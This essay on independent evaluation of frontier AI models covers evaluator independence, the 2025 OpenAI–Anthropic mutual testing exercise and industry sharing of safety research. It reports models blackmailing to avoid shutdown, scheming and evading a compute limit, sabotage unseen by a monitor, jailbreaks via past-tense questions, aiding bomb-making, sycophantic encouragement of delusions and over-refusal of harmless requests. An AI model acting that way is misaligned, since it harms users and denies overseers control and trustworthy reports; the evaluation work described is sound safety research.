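# Cooperation between frontier AI developers and independent evaluators: benefits, limits and conflicts of interest

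## Who tests advanced AI models, and what makes a test independent

Third-party evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) is the testing of a company's AI models by people who do not work for that company. It mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, which a small number of companies train. The best known of these developers, or labs, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They also test their own models, with far more inside knowledge than outsiders usually get, but they have a commercial interest in a good result. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, complained in a 2024 keynote that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to the Princeton blog Freedom to Tinker.

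By late 2026 the developers endorsed outside testing, at least in public. On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* pointed out that the signatories left open how such reviews should work. The pledge's effect therefore depends largely on what "independent" means.

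### What the tests measure and how developers use the results

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. A tester might put the model on a sealed-off computer network with a known security flaw, tell it to break in, and count how many of a hundred attempts succeed. The developer can use the score to estimate how much the model could help a criminal, though a high score does not mean the model is faulty.

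Behaviour evaluations examine what a model tends to do when it has several options. In May 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave various models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept closing off the model's milder options, which most of the press did not mention. The experiment therefore showed that the model could act this way under pressure, but did not estimate how often it would do so in ordinary use.

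Safeguard evaluations test the protections around a model, such as its training to refuse dangerous requests and the filters that screen its answers. The tester acts as an attacker and might repeatedly reword a request for weapon-making instructions to try to get it past the filter. Some of these evaluations test the company's own internal precautions. In March 2026, the evaluation nonprofit METR published the results of such an attack on the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company.

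Many developers have written policies that set out what they must do if a test gives a worrying result. METR introduced the idea of these frontier safety policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve of them. The policies are built around capability thresholds. The developer commits to adding stronger safeguards, and to testing them, if tests indicate that a model has crossed a threshold, such as being able to give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) described the process to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before the decision on release. If the tests reveal bad behaviour, the developer may postpone the release or disclose the behaviour in the system card, the document that reports a new model's tests and risks.

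The developer decides whether to release a model, and outside testers have no veto. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour, says in *A Science of Scheming* that it declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic still released the model that month.

Test results are also a less reliable basis for release decisions than the procedure suggests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure results hold outside the test setting. Apollo often tests a near-final checkpoint, a copy of the model saved late in training, and the finished product may differ from it. Testing just before release may also be too late. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers may use dangerous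 systems internally without ever releasing them. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has concluded that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", as quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The article also includes the argument that outsiders should test models during training.

### Who does the testing

Outside testing by arrangement with developers goes back at least to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. ARC Evals, a team within the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude with both companies' cooperation. Later that year, the team became a separate organisation called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR lists that work, dated 17 March 2023, as its earliest evaluation.

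A developer's own staff usually test a model first. They can examine almost anything, but they work to the company's release schedule. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of a test or to sign off early. A rival developer can also test a model, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with each other's models in 2025. Rivals have comparable skill and no obvious reason to flatter, but they may have a reason to find fault, or to go easy if their own model will be tested next.

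Commissioned evaluators test models at the developer's request, on agreed terms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* gives the developers' case for using them, which is that outsiders can confirm a company's safety claims and bring methods and expertise that the company lacks. METR concentrates on what models can do without human help and whether they could speed up AI research. Apollo Research looks for scheming, a model's covert pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend. Redwood Research joined METR in investigating a serious incident at OpenAI in 2026. Transluce is a research nonprofit whose published work includes an evaluation of how models behave around mental health. Irregular is a security company that tests how well models attack and defend computer systems. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, became one of OpenAI's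 embedded evaluators in November 2026, according to Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its systems and staff. Some of these organisations' work is not commissioned, and the same organisation can work with a developer one month and without its invitation the next.

The British and American governments also test models before release, through the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues credit both bodies with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. Both countries belong to an international network, NAAIMES (2026), whose ten members are nine states and the European Union.

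Anyone with an account can also test a model without asking the developer. METR labels each of the 22 entries on its list of evaluations and risk reviews either "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Only three have the second label, and all three concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba that anyone can download. Researchers who test a closed model uninvited have to use the public product and have little protection if the company objects. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) found that many researchers who discover a flaw never report it, partly because they lack legal protection and partly because no proper channel exists. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* presents an open letter asking companies to promise such protection to researchers who test in good faith.

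### Five questions about independence

Independence is an evaluator's freedom from influence by the developer whose model it tests. How independent an evaluator is depends on who chooses it, who pays it, what it can see, who sets the method, and who publishes the results.

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own embedded evaluators, and experts told Reuters this worries them. The power to choose can influence testers even if the developer never uses it to punish anyone, because testers who hope to be invited back have a reason to please the developer. Brundage and colleagues want standardised terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor.

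Developers can compensate evaluators without paying them fees. METR takes no money for its risk assessments, but developers give it access to unreleased models and free tokens, the units of text by which they measure usage. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that these benefits encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". A commercial evaluator that depends on its fees presumably has a stronger incentive to maintain such a relationship. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an association of evaluators, rules out any reward that depends on what the evaluator finds.

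An evaluator's access affects both the quality of a test and its independence, because the developer controls that access. A tester who works only from what the developer provides will miss whatever the developer withholds, and may not notice that anything is missing. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users at the end of 2025. The AI Evaluator Forum wants embedded evaluators to have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees.

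A test's method includes the choice of which questions to ask. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three outside researchers went to OpenAI's offices to investigate. The researchers kept to seven questions that the parties had agreed on beforehand (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). Honest answers to all seven could still leave other questions unexamined.

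Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI told Reuters that it does not seek to approve the full text of reports but does remove confidential information.

The five answers rarely all indicate the same degree of independence. METR needed no invitation to test DeepSeek's models and no consent to publish the results, but without the company's involvement it could not see DeepSeek's internal records or question its staff. When METR works in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic, it can see more but also depends more on the company. Goyal and colleagues describe the same tension across the field, where a few embedded evaluators have considerable access and a large number of more independent auditors have little.

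These questions may be too narrow if asked only about a single contract. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many evaluators have ties to the AI industry through shared donors and through staff who move back and forth. An evaluator could take no money from OpenAI for a test of an OpenAI model and still rely on a donor with a stake in the result. The question of who pays therefore has to cover the evaluator's whole income, and arguably the career prospects of its staff.

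### Competence and transparency are separate matters

Suppose a consumer charity buys an ordinary subscription with its own money, asks a model fifty questions about dangerous viruses, and declares the model safe. The test is independent of the developer, which did not choose or pay the charity, influence the questions, or see the report before it was published. But the report is worthless as evidence of safety, because nobody at the charity knows any virology and so they cannot tell whether a recipe from the model would work.

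Suppose a developer employs a virologist with twenty years' experience, who writes an excellent test and concludes that the model offers no useful help. She may well be right. But some of the model's answers will have been borderline, and an outsider cannot check how she judged them. She is also paid by the company, which hoped she would judge them a certain way. Her expertise makes an honest mistake less likely, but it does not remove her incentive to favour her employer.

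A developer might select, pay and instruct a consultancy that publishes all its prompts and transcripts, its scoring rules and even its contract. Readers can recheck the scoring and may catch an error. But if the developer told the consultancy to test only for virology, the published material will contain no chemistry results to check. Readers could notice that omission by reading the contract.

Real disputes conflate these properties. Transformer reported that in 2025 the UK AISI criticised much of the research on scheming for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. These criticisms are about competence and would apply to a badly designed test regardless of who funded it.

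### Shared evaluation

The term shared evaluation covers two arrangements. In one, the tested developer helps to design, pay for, run or publish the test. Apollo Research's 2025 study of scheming, carried out in partnership with OpenAI on OpenAI's models, is an example. The developer's help can make a test much better, since its staff know the model and can examine its internals, but it also gives the developer some influence over the result. When the findings are favourable, readers may not be able to tell from the report alone whether the model did well or the test was easy. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay by a writer who fears human extinction from AI, goes further and argues that outside evaluation as a whole has ended up helping the companies.

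In the other arrangement, several developers share a test or a tester. Apollo lists sixteen rounds of testing that it has contributed to system cards since August 2024, twelve for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor who works with several companies can compare them directly and carry good practice from one to the next. But if a scenario has a flaw that lets a deceptive model pass as honest, every developer that relies on it gets the same false reassurance, and their matching good results can look like independent confirmation when they all come from the same flaw. This problem has little to do with favouritism and would remain even if the tester were independent of every developer.

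## The 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind and reported how Anthropic's models did on OpenAI's tests. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, reported how OpenAI's models did on Anthropic's. Each company also ran the same tests on its own models for comparison, so both reports cover the same six models. Newer models have since superseded all six.

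### Models, access and safeguards

Four of the models were OpenAI's. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were general-purpose models that answered directly, while o3 and o4-mini were reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. The other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, could do either. OpenAI mostly tested the Claude models with reasoning on, but Anthropic turned it off in its largest test, so the two reports sometimes describe different configurations under the same model name.

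Each company tested the other's models through the public API, the interface that outside programmers use to send requests to a model. Neither tested the other's finished products, such as ChatGPT, which can add their own instructions and filters. Each company also relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models, because a filter that blocks a dangerous request prevents the tester from seeing how the model would have responded. The results therefore reflect the models' own training, and filters in the ordinary products might have blocked some of the requests that the testers made.

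OpenAI had slightly more access than Anthropic. It could read Claude's reasoning and quoted it at length, while Anthropic could not see the private reasoning text of OpenAI's models and had to leave out any test that needs it. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because its tools did not work with that model's API.

### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic tested the models mainly with an AI agent, a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The agent started from one of 250 short instructions about what to explore, then invented a setting and conversed with the model under test, playing the user. The ordinary Claude Opus 4 scored each transcript, in nearly all cases blind to which model had produced it. The scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Anthropic's researchers also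 read transcripts. Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores are meaningless because they depend on a fairly arbitrary set of starting instructions, but they think that clear gaps between models generally reflect real differences.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with misuse the most. Under operator instructions that encouraged compliance, they would help simulated users with requests such as shopping for nuclear materials on the dark web, making improvised bombs or planning an attack on a sporting event. A direct request was usually enough, though some cases took several tries or a thin excuse about research. In a milder case, a simulated financial firm wanted more fee income, and GPT-4.1 recommended leveraged funds and cryptocurrency for a 68-year-old retired widow who needed a steady income. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were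 the most cautious. o3's caution extended to harmless requests, which it clearly refused in about 4% of transcripts, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user, and Anthropic found that every model except o3 struggled with it to some degree. The worst cases involved simulated users with apparent delusions. Models typically disagreed at first and suggested professional help, but started to encourage the delusion after the user had ignored this for a few turns. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often. After an instruction to emphasise empathy, however, o3 also accepted a cancer patient's story that an oncologist was poisoning them and gave detailed advice on collecting evidence.

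Anthropic published no numbers from its automated tests of self-preservation, because the auditing agent often failed to set up the complicated scenarios properly and the judge lost track of what the tested model's actions had led to. Anthropic had better control over its hand-built scenarios, including the one that had led Claude Opus 4 to blackmail. GPT-4.1 behaved badly in these about as often as Anthropic's Sonnet models. The model o3 chose blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%, but Anthropic had to modify the scenario to run it on those two, so their figures are not comparable with the rest. Bowman and colleagues treat the scenarios as proof that all these models will misbehave under some prompts, and advise against using them to rank models.

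Anthropic tested for sabotage with a set of tasks called SHADE-Arena. The model gets an ordinary job and a harmful side job, and it succeeds if it completes the side job without a second model, the monitor, noticing. Claude models succeeded significantly more often than OpenAI's, but most of the gap disappeared when the researchers accounted for general competence by comparing success on the side job with success on the ordinary one. The comparison matters because a model that uses tools poorly will fail at both jobs, and Anthropic's setup discarded the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models between turns. After this adjustment, o3 was still less effective at sabotage than the researchers expected, and o4-mini was more effective. They considered all the success rates too low for acute concern.

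Anthropic also had a second agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, investigate each model 50 times without set scenarios. Each investigation took about a hundred turns. OpenAI's models again appeared somewhat easier to misuse, but this time o3 did no better than the Claude models, so its good record on misuse depended partly on which of Anthropic's tools was used.

### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI began with the instruction hierarchy, which says a model should put its built-in policy first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on it, then the user's. In one test, the developer's instructions contained a password, and the user tried to extract it with trick prompts. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. The Claude models also matched or slightly beat OpenAI's reasoning models on a harder version with a secret phrase, and they beat o3 at following the developer's instructions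 when a user pressed them over several turns to disobey. The Claude models had some odd failures. In one, Opus 4 identified the request as a trick and reasoned that it should return nothing, but then gave away the password while explaining that the user's input did not match it.

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in roughly 20 ways, such as translating or encoding it, to make about 1,200 prompts. Each model's score reflected its performance on the most harmful tenth of the attempts. The reasoning models all resisted well, with the Claude models slightly behind o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff then read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that errors by the automatic grader accounted for most of that gap. In one example, a landlord asked for a professional way to keep out disabled and elderly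 tenants. Opus 4 answered with lawful screening criteria and a reminder of the Fair Housing Act, but the grader marked this as a successful jailbreak.

One weakness that remained after the manual check was the Claude models' vulnerability to questions in the past tense. Both models answered a question about the most effective ways to promote racism when asked what had worked historically, while o3 and o4-mini still refused. In a gentler test, the model had to tutor a student in maths without giving away the answer. Sonnet 4 without reasoning did much better on this test than Opus 4 with reasoning.

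### Refusing to answer and answering wrongly

OpenAI tested the models for hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. It asked about details of real people's lives, such as birth dates and spouses, and used a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA. The models could not search the web. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions and so made few false statements. On the questions about people, o3 refused far less often and gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it also hallucinated more.

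Suppose two models each get 100 questions. The first declines 70 and gets 15 right and 15 wrong. The second answers all 100 and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. The first looks much better if we count wrong answers and much worse if we count right ones, but both are right half the time when they answer. Something similar happened on SimpleQA, where OpenAI found roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers for o3 and the two Claude models.

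Which model is better depends on how harmful a mistake is. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses *c* points, the first model scores 15 − 15*c* and the second 50 − 50*c*. The second is better when *c* is below 1, as it might be for somebody who will check the answer anyway. When *c* is above 1, the first is better, but both scores are negative, so a model that refused every question would beat both. Refusals improve a model's accuracy only if it declines questions it would have got wrong. The Claude models did not always do this. On music and entertainment, Sonnet 4 refused 81% of the questions and got only a quarter of the rest right.

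OpenAI acknowledges that the test conditions were artificial. With web search switched on, the questions became almost trivial for the models. In the questions about people, a biography with even one wrong detail was counted as a hallucination, which presumably put models that write longer answers at a disadvantage.

### The scheming test

OpenAI's scheming test, built with Apollo Research, consisted of 13 simulated jobs in which honesty conflicts with some other goal. In one, an agent can get a powerful tool only by promising its supervisor never to use it, and then discovers that the tool would produce a far better outcome. OpenAI ran each job 100 times per model, recorded how often the model schemed, and averaged the 13 rates.

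Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least overall. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without it, and o4-mini did about as badly. The two companies' models schemed almost equally, but their written reasoning differed. When o3 planned to deceive, it usually said so outright, which would help anyone monitoring it. Opus 4 tended to avoid words for lying. When confronted about evading a limit on computing power in one task, it planned to present this as a possible misunderstanding. Some models also remarked that the situation looked like a test, which makes their good behaviour harder to interpret.

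### What each company learned and changed

OpenAI described little of what it learned as new. It had already found internally that its reasoning models did well on such tests, and it was generally already working on the weaknesses that Anthropic reported. The subjects Anthropic chose were more novel. One was whistleblowing, which all six models occasionally attempted. In one simulation, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a drought and emailed journalists about executives who favoured luxury hotels over slums. OpenAI said that tests in such unusual areas helped confirm that its models behave well outside the domains it focuses on.

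OpenAI said its next model, GPT-5, was less sycophantic, hallucinated less and cooperated less with misuse. GPT-5 came out in early August, about a month after the testing ended, and OpenAI did not attribute any of these improvements to Anthropic's findings.

Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's results had taught it about limitations in its own models, but did not say which ones. It reported that Claude Opus 4.1, which it tested after the exercise, showed significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy. It had also changed its products' standing instructions to reduce sycophancy. Anthropic's own tests had measured both problems. OpenAI had recommended specific attention to Claude's refusals and low accuracy on factual questions, but Anthropic's closing reflections do not mention either.

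Neither company documented fixing a defect that its rival had found and it had missed. The benefits to the tests themselves were more visible. Anthropic saw how poorly its tooling suited models other than Claude, and OpenAI found that its grader made more mistakes on Claude's style of refusal than on that of OpenAI's models. A company that tests only its own models could easily miss such faults.

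### Does a rival's test make the result reliable?

A rival developer has two advantages as a tester. Bowman and colleagues point out that AI companies do much of the work on alignment evaluation internally and publish it late or never, so a rival has tests that no outside evaluator can run. Its researchers are also likely to think of scenarios worth testing that the developer's own team missed.

The results also contain some evidence of good faith. Anthropic reported that o3 was at least as well aligned as its own models. OpenAI reported that Claude led on the instruction hierarchy, and it discounted most of its own lead on jailbreaks. Such admissions deserve more trust than a company's praise for its own product because they go against its interests. Relations between the two companies were also not especially warm, as Anthropic withdrew another OpenAI team's access to Claude soon after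 the tests.

Even honest testing can mislead, and the most important source of error here was that each company had built its tests around its own models. OpenAI developed almost all of its scheming scenarios against its smaller reasoning models, chiefly o3-mini. In the test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that people had found by trying to break other models, and OpenAI itself said that Claude's good result was to be expected for this reason. Someone who had spent the same time attacking Claude would probably have found different prompts, and Claude might have done much worse on them. Passing a test designed around another company's models is therefore weak evidence of safety, while failing one is stronger evidence of a problem, since nobody designed the test to make that model fail. GPT-4.1, for example, misbehaved in blackmail scenarios that Anthropic had engineered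 around Claude's known problems.

Models can also fail because the tooling is unfamiliar. In most of its tests, Anthropic made OpenAI's models operate tools by typing commands into the conversation, in a format built for Claude, instead of using OpenAI's own mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all transcripts, often by saying they were using a tool and then not using it. Bowman and colleagues accept that this put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. They think it matters for the complicated scenarios about deception and self-preservation, but does not substantially change the findings on misuse and sycophancy. That seems right, since a model can give instructions for building a bomb without using tools.

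Anthropic used Claude to score both Claude and competing models, which raises a similar worry. Hiding the models' names prevents Claude from favouring a model by name, but it may still prefer answers that resemble its own, and it may miss the same problems when judging that it misses when being tested. Anthropic also read transcripts manually, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

The two companies exchanged results before publication. Anthropic said it did this to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings. The tooling problem shows why this was sensible, since OpenAI's engineers are best placed to recognize when a failure comes from the wrong command format. Seeing the results early also gives the tested company a chance to argue for softer wording or omissions. Neither company described what, if anything, changed after the exchange, so readers cannot tell whether it served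 only to correct errors.

The results also could not have stopped a release, because all six models were already on public sale when the testing began, and GPT-5 was available before the reports came out. Anthropic found this somewhat reassuring, since months of public use make further major surprises less likely. But because the models were already public, the exercise provides little evidence of how the arrangement would work if a rival found something alarming a week before a launch.

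Each company had commercial reasons both to embarrass the other and to be polite. They compete for the same customers, and VentureBeat presented the exercise as a help to businesses choosing between models, although both companies had warned against close comparisons. But a harsh report could provoke a harsh reply. Anthropic concluded overall that no model from either developer was "egregiously misaligned", which suited both companies. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, an article on an investment site, Ehsan (2026) warns that two dominant companies could end up certifying each other and keeping smaller competitors out, with little gain in safety. The 2025 reports contain too many unflattering details to fit that description, but regular exercises with commercial value might come closer to it.

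Both companies made modest claims about their results. OpenAI wrote that it would be inappropriate to draw "sweeping claims" from them, because it had used its internal tests with minimal adjustments and its approach might have small inconsistencies. It also cautioned that the tests deliberately put models in difficult situations and do not directly represent how models misbehave in ordinary use. Bowman and colleagues called their assessments exploratory and were unsure how many of their alarms were false and how many real problems they had missed. A rival's participation does not settle either question, but outsiders could make more progress by rerunning the tests, and Anthropic had begun to release some of its materials for that purpose, including SHADE-Arena.

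### Whether the exercise has been repeated

As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have published a second round, and no other developer appears to have joined one. Anthropic indicated in its 2025 report that it expected closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of its testing, because they take a lot of organising and often require expertise in models the tester does not know well. It considered releasing tests openly easier to expand. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that automates conversations of the kind its auditing agent held, and it later published results on newer frontier models using an updated version. Anyone can run Petri on a competitor's model without negotiating with the competitor, but they do not get the competitor's help or relaxed filters.

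In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had discussed a new agreement to test each other's models. According to a summary by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*, the talks had taken place earlier that year and concerned a legally binding contract. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. The contract would have given the tests a firmer legal basis than in 2025 but kept one of the main limits of that exercise, the restriction to models already on sale.

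Accounts of what happened next conflict. The Taiwanese summary left open whether the companies had concluded the deal, and neither company would comment. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described the negotiations as still under way on 22 September. Two days later Ehsan wrote that the companies had abandoned the deal at the contract stage for unknown reasons, but his source was a podcast's summary of other reporting. He suggested that legal liability makes such deals unattractive, because a company that releases a model after a rival's written warning has created evidence against itself. This explanation is plausible, but nobody involved has confirmed it.

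Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. He did not say that this included testing one another's models. When OpenAI widened its external testing that November, it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, none of which is a rival developer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that these firms can get access to source code and training data, and that Apollo can also get access to some unreleased models. Anthropic had far less access in 2025. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor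 by 31 December 2026. The milestones that the White House announced on 3 December do not include developers testing each other's models.

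## Why competing developers share safety research, and what they hold back

Competing developers share some of their safety research, even though safety tests are expensive to build. The usual argument for sharing has two premises.

One reason competing developers share safety research is that the same knowledge can be useful to several companies. A jailbreak that works on one model may also work on another, and a company can tell others about it without losing that knowledge itself. Tests transfer less easily, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed when they tested each other's models in 2025, but each company still found faults in the other's models.

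The other premise is that an accident at one developer harms the rest. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later cited the incident as a reason for the industry to slow down, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's guide *AI Pacing Agreements*. A government's reaction to one developer can also affect the others. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* links rivals' support for a common standards body to the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 about a month earlier, after which every developer knew that Washington could shut down a leading model overnight.

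If both premises hold, each developer is better off when all share than when none do. But a developer may do better still by using the others' research while withholding its own. Over 1,200 employees of frontier developers described a similar problem in a 2026 open letter about the pace of AI development. The letter describes every company as being under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (reprinted in the newsletter thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

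### A worked example

Imagine two developers that each have a test the other lacks. Giving the test away costs the giver 2, in staff time and lost advantage, and is worth 5 to the rival. The rival can now find a fault it would have missed, which makes an industry-wide accident less likely and lowers the giver's own exposure by some amount *r*. The numbers are invented. Each developer's payoff is 5 if it receives a test, plus *r* − 2 if it gives one:

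| What happens | Payoff if *r* = 1 | Payoff if *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both give | 4 | 6 |
| The developer only receives | 5 | 5 |
| The developer only gives | −1 | 1 |
| Neither gives | 0 | 0 |

When *r* is 1, each developer does better by withholding. It gets 5 instead of 4 if its rival shares, and 0 instead of −1 if its rival withholds. Both therefore withhold and get 0, although each would get 4 if both shared. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When *r* is 3, a developer that shares gets 6 instead of 5 if its rival shares, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival withholds, so each shares without needing a promise from the other.

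The 5 that a developer might receive depends only on what its rival does, so it has no effect on the developer's own decision. The developer gains by sharing only if *r* is greater than what it loses by sharing. We should therefore expect developers to share information when they lose little by doing so and when it concerns accidents that would hurt all of them, such as a model helping someone to make a pathogen. For an ordinary product fault, *r* may be close to zero, or negative if the fault would have driven the rival's customers to the developer that shared the information.

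Developers can still have reason to cooperate when *r* is 1 if they exchange research repeatedly. Suppose each developer keeps giving until the other refuses once, then stops for good. A developer that withholds gets 5 once and nothing afterwards, while one that gives gets 4 in every round. Giving is at least as good if there is always at least a 20% chance of another round. But this assumes that the rival notices a refusal immediately, and in practice it may not know whether a company kept a test back or never had one. If noticing took three rounds, the chance of another round would have to be at least about 58%. The threat of losing future exchanges also does little to deter a company that expects to pull so far ahead that it no longer needs the others.

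Reputation is another possible reward. A record of openness may help a company with recruits and regulators. When *r* is 1, any reputational gain above 1 would make giving worthwhile, but companies earn that gain only for sharing that outsiders can see. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets that OpenAI uses to measure how well a monitor can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought. Any rival can use them, and OpenAI gets public credit that it would not get for confidentially warning Google about a dangerous prompt.

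An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, suggests that a company's lawyers and press office might be more willing to approve sharing sensitive research privately with other labs than publishing it, since there is less risk of bad publicity. However, a company that shares its research privately also gives up the reputational benefit of publishing it.

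### The Frontier Model Forum

The main private channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit that started in July 2023. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its executive director's testimony to a congressional subcommittee (Meserole, 2026). TechCentral described Elon Musk's xAI as the only major frontier developer outside the forum.

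In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information voluntarily. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information they can share: vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks and acting without human control. The scope is deliberately narrow and mostly fits what the example predicts, since these dangers could harm every member. Legal caution may explain the scope equally well, as the Forum spent about a year working out with its members' lawyers and experts what they could exchange.

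The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that the Forum has used it to develop guidance on requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. The update says this sharing has helped members make their models safer, but it gives no numbers and does not name a fault that anyone fixed as a result. The agreement is not public, as the online comment pointed out, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it.

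Some of the sharing also protects revenue. According to the article *Frontier Model Forum*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum in April 2026 to share ways of detecting adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. The companies presented this as a defence against Chinese copying. A copied model may lack the original's safeguards, but it also takes customers from the original's developer, so the companies would have good reason to cooperate on detection even if they cared nothing about safety.

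### Keeping the chain of thought readable

Developers have cooperated more openly on chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well an overseer can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading its written reasoning. Delaney, Guest and Araujo explain in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models, like people, need to work through complex problems in steps, so a monitor that reads the steps can intervene before the model acts on a bad intention.

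*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called monitoring models' written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity". Its 41 authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, as well as of METR, Apollo Research and the UK AISI. Publishing such an argument does their employers little commercial harm, since it reveals no product secrets, but acting on it could do much more. New designs may let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, or communicate with one another in a form that people cannot read. If such a design also performs better, a developer that rejects it may fall behind a competitor that adopts it.

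A common standard could reduce this pressure by applying the same limit to everyone. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (September 2026) set out what such a standard might require. Each company would report the "opaque serial depth" of its most capable models, including internal prototypes. This is roughly the longest chain of computation a model can complete before it has to write anything readable. Companies would also test whether they could train a model to hide its reasoning from a monitor, let outside experts review the results about every six months, and publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability.

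Redwood Research accepts that this would give away some intellectual property, but tries to limit how much. The outside experts could check a model's reported depth by interviewing employees, without seeing the model's design. Employees would also have a way to report false claims to the experts. A company could express the depth as a multiple of a freely downloadable model's depth, calculated by the same method.

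*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators that companies could reasonably publish, and finds that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published all four.

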